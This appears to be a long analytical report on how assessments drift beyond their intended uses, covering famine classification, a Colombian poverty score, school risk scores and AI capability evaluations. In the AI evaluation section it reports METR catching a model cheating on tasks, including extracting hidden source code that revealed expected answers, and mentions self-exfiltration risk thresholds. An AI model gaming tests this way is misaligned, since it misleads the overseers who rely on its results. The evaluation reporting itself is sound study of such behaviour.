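All three teams chose people for their knowledge or position, so their results cannot show how common an opinion is among everyone who uses the IPC. The "about half" in Tiba's study is especially uncertain, because only about half of the people the IPC contacted agreed to an interview. If half of those interviewed doubted the IPC's role in targeting, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 25 percent (if none of the others shared the doubt) to 75 percent (if all of them did).

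When many people report the same thing, the evidence for it can also seem stronger than it is. IPC analysts, donors and UN staff attend the same meetings, so one story about an inflated count could reach all 21 people Lentz and colleagues interviewed. Maxwell and Hailey compared accounts from several people in each type of organisation, which helps to expose one person's mistake or lie but not a rumour that everyone believes. The studies also drew on overlapping groups of people, since Lentz and colleagues included members of the famine committee on which Maxwell and Hailey sit.

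The most reliable accounts describe events that someone could witness, such as the suppression of a report in South Sudan, or the government analysts there who lost their jobs after the famine declaration and later got them back. Accounts of motive are less reliable. A donor has a reason to suspect inflation, because it makes giving less than the appeal requested seem reasonable. An analyst who blames political pressure may be protecting her own reputation. A former working group member told Lentz and colleagues that the process "probably" overestimates the population, but this was a guess about the total, even though the member had been present for the process.

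The IPC's study has a different problem, which is that IPC and Cadre Harmonisé staff selected the interviewees. Critics may have been less likely to be invited, and those who took part may have been polite. This makes it more striking that so many argued against a larger role for the IPC. But the IPC did not clearly stand to gain from support for a larger role. Finer breakdowns would make its work more relevant, but they would also add costs and attract criticism, and an earlier survey for FAO's 2022 evaluation had found that users gave them low priority.

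Even an honest and well-informed official may be wrong about what drove a decision. A planner might say that she used the IPC phase because nothing else existed, when she would have used it anyway because her donor required it. Researchers could separate these explanations by following districts where a new household register becomes available. If planners there stop using the phase to choose recipients, the lack of other data was probably a cause, and if they don't, donor rules or habit are more likely. None of the three studies made this comparison, so the drivers they list are plausible causes, in no order of importance.

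### The producers' reply

People who run the IPC can object that much of this treats success as a fault. Tiba describes the IPC's core mandate as serving the aid industry with "high quality information on population groups". On that view, an analyst who gives a donor a more useful breakdown is doing her job even if the 2004 design did not include it, and refusing on those grounds would fail the people who need aid. The IPC also cannot stop a newspaper or a finance ministry from quoting its figures in ways it never intended.

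The reply is sound but incomplete. An assessment's purposes can legitimately grow, as the IPC's did when its partners added special evidence rules for famine. But its usefulness to decision makers depends on what the data can support as well as on what they want to know. For example, even if an analyst is eager to help, a district survey cannot produce a list of the hungriest families.

She can still help by saying which part of the decision her results support. An official in Burkina Faso told Tiba's team that the province of Soum had been in Phase 3 for two years running, but that there were no data for its communes. The official's organisation asked aid workers there which communities were worst affected and adapted its response to their answers.

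## Statistical tests: what happens to scores that carry money

Many interviewees believed that the IPC's counts are inflated. Statisticians can test part of that belief, because money and attention depend on the 20 percent threshold between Phase 2 and Phase 3, the phase that signals a need for urgent action. A team would have a reason to report 20 percent instead of 15 if it wanted to attract money, or 15 instead of 20 if it feared accusations of exaggeration. If teams did either often enough, scores would pile up on one side of the threshold.

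### How a bunching test works

Economists have used this kind of test to study taxes. If a higher tax rate starts at a certain income, and far more people report incomes just below that level than just above it, the threshold has probably changed what people earn or what they report. In *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, Lentz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the IPC in four steps:

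1. They took 9,394 area assessments made in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, and sorted them by the share of people in Phase 3 or worse, in steps of 5 percentage points.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of areas at each step. They left out the steps near the threshold one at a time, so that a pile-up there would not pull the curve towards itself.
3. They used the curve to estimate how many areas each step would contain if the threshold did not exist.
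4. They subtracted the expected number from the observed number. A positive result at a step is an excess, and a negative result is a shortage.

The test assumes that true hunger varies smoothly across thousands of districts. Some districts do have 15 percent of their people in crisis, but there is no natural reason for 15 percent to be much more common than slightly higher or lower shares.

### The pile-up below 20 percent

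Lentz and colleagues found 46 percent more areas than the curve predicted at the 15 percent step, but 3 percent fewer at the 20 percent step, 15 percent fewer at 25 percent and 19 percent fewer at 30 percent. The 3 percent shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. The table applies these percentages to made-up expected counts.

| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Areas expected | Areas observed | Difference |
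|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1,000 | 1,460 | +460 |
| 20 percent | 1,200 | 1,164 | −36 |
| 25 percent | 1,240 | 1,054 | −186 |
| 30 percent | 1,200 | 972 | −228 |

In both the study and the table, the excess at 15 percent is about as large as the three shortages combined, as we would expect if teams had moved areas down from the higher steps. Inflation would have produced an excess at 20 percent or just above it.

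The pile-up remained with curves of other shapes, in different years and places, and in assessments that teams had not rounded to the nearest 5 percent. The data have other peaks, such as one at 50 percent in South Sudan and Yemen. The neighbouring steps there don't have fewer areas than expected, so those peaks may only reflect a habit of rounding to a half.

A bunching test shows only the net effect of all the pressures on the teams. If local officials pushed 100 areas up across the threshold and cautious analysts pulled 300 down, the test would show a net 200 areas moving down. The result is therefore strong evidence that inflation was not the usual pattern near the threshold, but some districts may still have inflated counts.

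Lentz and colleagues also write that 46 percent of the areas now in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse, but this does not follow from their result. With 1,460 areas observed and 1,000 expected, the excess is 460 out of 1,460, or about 32 percent of the areas at the 15 percent step. Phase 2 also includes areas at 5 and 10 percent, so the share of all Phase 2 areas with the wrong rating would be smaller.

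The number of people involved is also fairly small. An area at the 15 percent step averages about 380,000 inhabitants, so if its true share is 25 percent, the team has missed 38,000 people. The researchers added up such cases and estimated that areas near the threshold account for only about 6.5 percent of all the people the IPC misses.

### The estimate that one in five people is missed

The much larger estimate comes from a separate comparison that covers scores at every level. For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers had the household indicators that the teams used. They calculated the share of people each indicator placed in Phase 3 or worse, took the simple average, and compared it with the team's own figure. For example, if four indicators give 20, 25, 35 and 40 percent, the average is 30 percent. A team that reports 25 percent in a district of 200,000 people counts 10,000 fewer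 people than the average implies.

Across the whole sample, the averages imply 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the teams counted 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is 23 percent of the larger total, so the researchers say the IPC misses more than one person in five. Tasoff (2025), in *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, a university news report, gives the same figures for the version published in *Nature Food*. An earlier draft by Lentz, Michelson, Baylis and a fourth researcher, *Global Population of Acutely Hungry is Underestimated by ¼*, put the shortfall at one in four. Analysts assessed some districts repeatedly, so the sample counts some people more than once, and the proportion is therefore more informative than the total of 66.2 million.

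In 25 of the sample's 27 rounds of national analysis, the teams' figures were below the indicator average more often than above it. In some areas, the team's figure was up to 40 percentage points lower.

Nobody has a true count to compare with either figure. The average depends on the same imperfect indicators that the teams had, and the IPC trains its analysts not to rely on a simple average. In Tete, Mozambique, analysts made an allowance for the local diet, which the researchers' method would have treated as an undercount.

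To test for this problem, Lentz and colleagues repeated the comparison, leaving out a different indicator each time. The shortfall remained, so no single indicator explains it. But this test would not detect the problem if one indicator were misleading in Mozambique and a different one in Yemen, and analysts in both countries were right to discount them.

For each area, the researchers also took the indicator that placed the most people in Phase 3 or worse, then added up those counts. The total was 488.2 million people, more than twice the IPC's figure. They treat this as an upper limit, since the highest of several uncertain measurements will usually overstate the true value.

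Correcting an IPC count by adding 29 percent would itself be mandate drift. The researchers describe their methods as "diagnostic, not prescriptive" and say they cannot identify which populations the teams undercounted. If a team had correctly counted 100,000 people, the adjustment would raise the figure to 129,000. It would also be wrong for Phase 4 or worse, where the researchers found no evidence of undercounting.

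### Why a team might count too low

The shortfall was larger where the indicators disagreed more. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, told Tasoff that her team thinks IPC analysts undercount when in doubt because they worry about being accused of overestimating. If that explanation is right, the suspicion of inflated estimates that came up in the interviews contributes to the undercounting.

The same pattern could arise even if teams did not fear criticism. Suppose three indicators each show 20 percent of people in crisis, and a fourth shows 60 percent because of an unusual local diet. The average is 30 percent. A team that correctly ignores the fourth indicator reports 20 percent and appears to have undercounted by 10 points. The misleading indicator has increased both the disagreement among the indicators and the apparent undercount.

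Food aid is another possible cause, because analysts may lower a figure when they expect deliveries. The researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where they found a weak relationship and could not rule out this explanation. Political pressure to report less hunger, which Maxwell and Hailey documented in several countries, would also push counts down. Bunching shows that something happens at the threshold but not why, since analysts could produce the same pattern out of fear, caution or obedience to a minister.

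The pile-up below 20 percent is harder to explain by misleading indicators. When the researchers predicted the counts from how the teams typically treated each indicator, the predictions did not have the same peak. The threshold therefore seems to have influenced the teams' judgement. The IPC deserves some credit for making the study possible, since it approached the researchers in 2021 to evaluate its system, according to the University of Illinois.

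### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia provides clearer evidence of how a score can be affected when money depends on it. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the poverty score that decided who could receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The government had designed the score to select recipients, so the case is not an example of mandate drift, but it shows that high stakes can affect a score even when officials use it for its original purpose.

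Municipal staff interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families generally qualified for the insurance with a score of 47 or less. The data cover about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, scores piled up just below 47, more so over the following years. Camacho and Conover calculated scores from three household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which used similar questions but did not affect anyone's benefits. These scores had no jump at 47.

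Some of the interview records also looked fabricated. The researchers found about 415,000 people in families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of them, 97 percent had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk.

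Most recorded scores matched what the formula gave for the recorded answers. So in most cases nobody had typed a lower score over the true one, and any cheating must have happened in the answers, where an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have missed it.

The pile-up was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that some politicians used access to benefits to win votes. Before 1998, when many families thought an interview alone would qualify them, some municipalities had instead conducted unusually many interviews just before elections. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their parties or run for another office later. Families also had reasons to lie, and some reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview, so the link with elections does not rule out other motives.

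The Colombian study is more convincing about causes than the IPC study because it compares scores from before and after officials learned the formula, and also compares them with surveys in which nobody had a reason to cheat. The IPC study has neither comparison, and there is no similar set of IPC assessments from before the 20 percent rule mattered to donors.

The direction of the distortion also differed. In Colombia, a local official could gain votes by making a family look poorer and faced few consequences, since the central government set the rules for the programmes. An IPC team, by contrast, has to reach a consensus and defend its figure to sceptical donors and sometimes to an embarrassed government. Campbell's law correctly predicts pressure on both scores, but predicting which way they will move requires knowing who gains and who objects.

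Keeping the formula secret might reduce cheating, which increased after the government shared it, but secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge mistakes, as Eric Loomis argued about COMPAS. Camacho and Conover found some evidence that local scrutiny could help. The pile-up was smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, where residents may have been better able to watch their officials.

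Manipulation also makes a score less useful for research. Miller (2013) describes how a later study of the health insurance could not rely on the official scores to compare families on either side of the cutoff, so the researchers calculated new scores from independent household surveys. An agency that plans to attach money to an assessment could prepare for this by running a small parallel survey that doesn't affect anyone's aid.

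### Similar hunger, different counts

Two countries with the same survey results can report different numbers even without manipulation. *Inside the black box* examined how teams turned their indicators into a count in assessments covering 742 million people.

The indicators often gave different results. Where teams put 30 percent of people in Phase 3 or worse, the reduced Coping Strategies Index alone implied about 20 percent on average, while the Food Consumption Score alone implied 67 percent. Only 3 percent of the assessments put an area in a phase outside the range its indicators allowed. This shows that teams follow the rules, but it is a weak test, because when the indicators point to Phases 1, 2 and 3, the rules allow a team to choose any of them.

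To see how the teams resolved these disagreements, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

**share in Phase 3 or worse = (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + ... + other influences**

Each indicator's value is the share of people it places in Phase 3 or worse. The teams do not set weights, so the researchers estimated the weights that would best reproduce the teams' counts. These weights differed between countries and, in the three countries with several rounds of data, from one round to the next.

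Local knowledge could justify some of these differences. Livestock sales reveal little about hunger in a region where few families own animals, so a team there should give them little weight. Changes within a country are harder to explain this way, because diets and farming seldom change much between two rounds. Some of the weights also conflict with the manual, which says the reduced Coping Strategies Index cannot separate Phases 3, 4 and 5. In one group of assessments, teams seem to have relied on it considerably more when counting people in Phase 4 or worse than when counting those in Phase 3 or worse.

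The weights can greatly affect how a donor divides money. Two countries with 2 million people each might have identical survey results, in which the Food Consumption Score implies that 60 percent of people are in crisis and the coping index implies 20 percent.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Food Consumption Score | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the coping index | 0.25 | 0.75 |
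| Share in Phase 3 or worse | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| People in Phase 3 or worse | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Share of an $80 million budget | $50 million | $30 million |

If both teams had used the same weights, each country would have received $40 million. The unequal division may still be right if people in country B normally eat a narrow diet, as in Tete. The donor cannot tell from the counts alone, because the explanation is in the teams' worksheets and discussions.

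Comparing crises is an intended use of the IPC, and the evidence is good enough for some comparisons. If one country reports 60 percent of its people in Phase 3 or worse and another reports 10 percent, different weights are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Dividing a budget in exact proportion to the counts is harder to justify, because a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points could come from the teams' judgement alone.

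A donor could test a planned division of funds by recalculating the counts with each set of weights. If the amounts barely change, the disagreement does not matter for that decision. If they change as much as in the table, the donor could ask both teams why they trusted one indicator over another. *Inside the black box* similarly recommends that teams document when and why they consider an indicator more or less useful.

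The researchers had the indicators but not the information about prices, weather, fighting or aid that the teams also consider, and these unseen factors accounted for 35 to 44 percent of the variation. Some of what looks like inconsistency may therefore be good analysis. Their sample also contained no areas in Phase 5 and very few in Phase 1, so the findings apply mainly to the middle of the scale.

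### Rating areas and choosing households

WFP's household method, CARI, avoids the problem of changing weights by using a fixed formula. It scores each household from 1 to 4 on its current food consumption and again on its capacity to cope, then averages the two scores. A household with a poor diet (4) but a fairly good capacity to cope (2) averages 3, which WFP calls moderately food insecure.

Rose and Collins (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*, compared the two methods using 1,044 area results from 11 countries. WFP sponsored their study at Tulane University. On average, CARI placed 42 percent of an area's people in its two worst classes, while the IPC placed 29 percent in Phase 3 or 4.

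This gap fits the finding that IPC teams undercount hungry people but does not independently confirm it, because CARI and the IPC use several of the same indicators, often from the same WFP surveys. If poor scores reflect a monotonous local diet, CARI will overstate hunger for the same reason the simple average did.

For choosing areas, their order can matter more than their exact percentages. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.58, where 1 means they ranked all the areas in the same order and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The correlation varied widely by country.

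| Country | IPC: average share at high risk | CARI: average share at high risk | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 22 percent | 23 percent | 0.91 |
| Pakistan | 26 percent | 58 percent | 0.56 |
| Zimbabwe | 26 percent | 17 percent | 0.34 |
| Ethiopia | 27 percent | 36 percent | 0.08 |

In Pakistan, the two methods disagree greatly about how many people need help but agree moderately about which districts are worst off, so an agency with a fixed amount of food could use either ranking with some confidence. In Ethiopia, the totals are closer but the rankings barely agree, so the choice of method would largely determine which districts received the food.

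Rose and Collins conclude that CARI is suitable for targeting households and the IPC for building agreement about areas. But their tests compared area totals, which provide no evidence that CARI identifies the right families. If CARI wrongly flags 150 households in a village and misses another 150 that are hungry, its total will be right, but 150 hungry families will get nothing. Only a check of individual households, such as repeat visits by staff who do not know the original scores, would reveal the errors. CARI also classifies only the households that WFP surveys, so the agency still has to find hungry households it did not survey.

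Rose and Collins propose using CARI figures in global reports for countries without an IPC analysis. This would fill gaps in coverage, since WFP uses CARI in 82 countries, while the IPC and its West African counterpart cover about 56. But the two methods are not interchangeable. By the study's averages, a country of 10 million people would have 4.2 million in need under CARI and 2.9 million under the IPC. If that country later adopted the IPC, the global total could fall by 1.3 million without any change in hunger.

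Global reports could show CARI figures in a separate column, as long as they do not add them to the IPC total. Publishing both figures where both exist would also help donors see how far they differ. People interviewed by Rose and Collins said that CARI results are currently kept out of public releases in countries with an active IPC process, to avoid confusion.

### Predicting risk and choosing whom to help

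Even a list that correctly identified the worst-off households might not show where a programme would do the most good. Schools have the same problem with pupils who might drop out. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, using more than 40 facts about each pupil. The department said the predictions could lead to interventions that keep pupils in school. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which draws partly on work by Perdomo and colleagues, the department gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores.

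A head teacher with a high-risk pupil still has to decide what would help, and the pupils at highest risk may not gain the most. The following invented numbers describe a tutoring programme with room for 100 pupils.

| | Highest-risk pupils | Medium-risk pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Would drop out without tutoring | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Would drop out with tutoring | 78 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Dropouts prevented | 2 | 15 |

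The risk scores in this example are perfectly accurate, but a school that gave all its places to the highest-risk pupils would prevent 13 fewer dropouts. Those pupils may need something other than tutoring, such as help with a family crisis or a paid job. The school could not find out which kind of help works by making its predictions more accurate.

A family that lacks food will usually benefit from food aid, so severity is a better guide to benefit in a hungry district than dropout risk is in a school. But severity is still an incomplete guide. A programme that gives families seeds, for example, might help those in Phase 2 or 3 more than those in Phase 5, who could be too weak to plant the seeds or have to eat them.

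*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Such an experiment tests the warnings together with schools' responses to them, which makes it a much better check than predictive accuracy alone. However, it does not show whether the highest-risk pupils were the best ones to help. To find out, a school would have to offer the same programme to pupils at several levels of risk, ideally chosen by lottery within each level, and compare the results. Wisconsin did not systematically record what schools did in response to the scores, so its 11 years of predictions provide little evidence about which pupils benefited from help.

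## Documents on AI evaluations: stated purposes and present uses

Like the IPC's partners, many makers of AI evaluations publish what their results can and cannot support. Forecasters, journalists, AI companies and investors use those results, so readers can compare the published limits with how these groups use the results.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, is best known for its time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

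**log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)**

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR chooses a and b to fit the system's results, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. For example, it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR used this estimate in judging that the model was a low-risk step towards automating AI research or copying itself out of human control.

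Tracking the overall trend is also an intended use. In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the measure's main authors, who considered the rate of growth more important than any one model's score. Over the long run, the horizon had doubled every six to seven months, and at that rate it would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030.

METR also says that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work alone, and that a horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can take over people's jobs. It adds that a manager could not safely delegate every task shorter than eight hours to a system with that horizon, because some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more.

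### One model at several success rates

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes. A curve of the type METR uses then implies the following task lengths.

| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 hours |
| 80 percent | 30 minutes |
| 90 percent | 9 minutes |
| 98 percent | 42 seconds |

A programmer who can check the output and try again may care about the four-hour figure. A bank that wants to automate payments needs something closer to the last row, which is the least trustworthy. According to the METR note, measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far more than METR has.

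According to the note, even the 80 percent figure began as "kind of an afterthought". In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. At those limits, the invented model's 50 percent horizon would fall to 2 hours 36 minutes and its 80 percent horizon would rise to one hour, reducing the ratio between them from 8 to 2.6.

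Official summaries can give very different impressions without contradicting each other. METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) stated that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. A business deciding what to delegate would learn more from the second statement, but would still need to know what "reliably" meant.

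### From a trend to a date

A forecaster who assumes steady growth can turn a horizon into a date:

**months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)**

If METR has overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the growth rate stays the same and AI systems reach any given horizon one doubling later, or four months at the recent pace. The trend can therefore be accurate even when individual scores are not. The kind of work has a larger effect on timing. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI system operates a computer by looking at the screen. If those horizons also double every four months, they reach any given length 21 to 27 months later than the software horizons do.

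The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the time horizon as an anchor for its forecasts. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the group as calling METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's model must also assume how much easier or harder each further doubling becomes. According to METR's January note, changing that assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to settle it.

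The forecasters state their assumption, and extrapolating the trend is close to what METR intended. This use would become mandate drift if a government scheduled a safety programme to finish before 2028 because it believed METR had measured that date.

Witkin objects more fundamentally that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Its tasks can be scored by a computer and involve no other people, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR acknowledges these differences from knowledge work but still defends the growth rate for software and research tasks. The disagreement depends on whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones, which later evidence can test.

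Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed at 80 percent success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only a few months, and employees may give systems harder work as they improve.

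METR released new results the same day in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The updated tests include longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

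These results support a forecast about checkable coding tasks better than one about research as a whole. They cover only two kinds of task, which is too few to establish how far judgement lags.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how people took METR's original study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the technical report but accused METR of omitting the report's qualifications from a blog post and tweets. If he was right, METR itself contributed to the drift, which its later lists of limitations partly corrected.

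### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Time to reach 167 hours |
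|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 16 months |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 5 months |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Already past it |

The last column applies the formula above with a doubling every four months. The choice of scoring rule alone moves the date by well over a year.

An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because the work did not get done. A risk assessor must apply that rule more carefully, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming either that the model could have solved the task or that it couldn't, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. For a security team, the cheating itself may be the most useful finding.

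METR considered none of the three horizon figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR also warned the public against relying on its evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. A minister who cited the evaluation as proof that independent inspectors had cleared the model would be ignoring that warning.

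### ARC-AGI-3 and claims about general intelligence

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI system learns in unfamiliar, puzzle-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation runs it with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

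ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness (at a cost of $26,000) and 99.9 percent with the adapter ($19,000). Memory seems to account for much of the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

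Both scores are accurate, and each suits a different use. A company that will run Astra with OpenAI's own software has good reason to look at the 99.9 percent score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar case in July. A researcher comparing models, however, needs to use the same harness for each.

Much of the launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged that its own launch report had done so. This comparison shows a gain of 92.1 percentage points, which overstates the new model's improvement because 37.2 of those points come from giving Astra a different harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is still large, at 54.9 points.

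OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, went further, telling reporters that people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize's organisers cautioned that saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI, because its closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. On OpenAI's launch page, the foundation's president praised the model specifically for reaching human parity "on the benchmark".

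Using the score as proof of AGI therefore contradicts its makers' own account of it. Whether this is mandate drift depends on what people did because of the claim. A remark at a news conference is not in itself a decision, and Brockman could have made the same claim based on Astra's mathematics or coding results. A clear case would be a contract that released a company from its obligations once it achieved AGI, with a panel using the 99.9 percent score to decide whether it had.

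### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards after release. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far such models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI said it did this to show defenders how long they have to prepare before today's most advanced attack skills become available without safeguards.

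AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI stated that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

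Some press reports kept to that limit better than others. The Decoder specified cyber capabilities throughout its summary. The headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) omitted the word "cyber", though the first sentence included it. The article later warned that open models make "cyber and biological capabilities" more accessible, although AISI had not tested biology. NDTV opened its report with a general claim that Chinese models were catching up with American ones and gave the four to seven months as the overall gap.

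At least one document for policymakers gave a more careful estimate. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) put the lag at 3 to 12 months, "varying across capabilities".

The qualification matters because other estimates use different measures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) combined tests from five domains. Its later assessment of GLM-5.2 compared the model's overall capabilities with those of an American model from December 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an index from the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match earlier frontier scores.

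| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| CAISI | Five domains combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber, both kinds of test | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall capabilities | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Not limited to cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

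An official who took AISI's five-month figure as DeepSeek's general lag would be three months below CAISI's estimate. Some of that difference may come from the choice of tests and comparison models rather than the domain. For GLM-5.2, by contrast, the cyber figure would have been a reasonable guess for overall capability, but only by luck.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in skill. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the recent jump by the best closed ones. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested the newer Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 software-exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

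### Thresholds that restrict release

Some uses that look like drift are planned, such as using a capability test to trigger safeguards. In their safety frameworks, AI companies name dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several also released models with extra safeguards that year, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

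In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its lower "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical risks, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and said the results did not reflect performance with them on. The finding is good evidence that strong safeguards are necessary, but it is not evidence of whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

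Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to apply. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company must have extra security and monitoring measures in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached that point, and METR spent 11 weeks examining the claim.

METR's evidence included Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index was built to compare models, but METR used it to measure the speed of research, which requires a point on the index to represent the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale.

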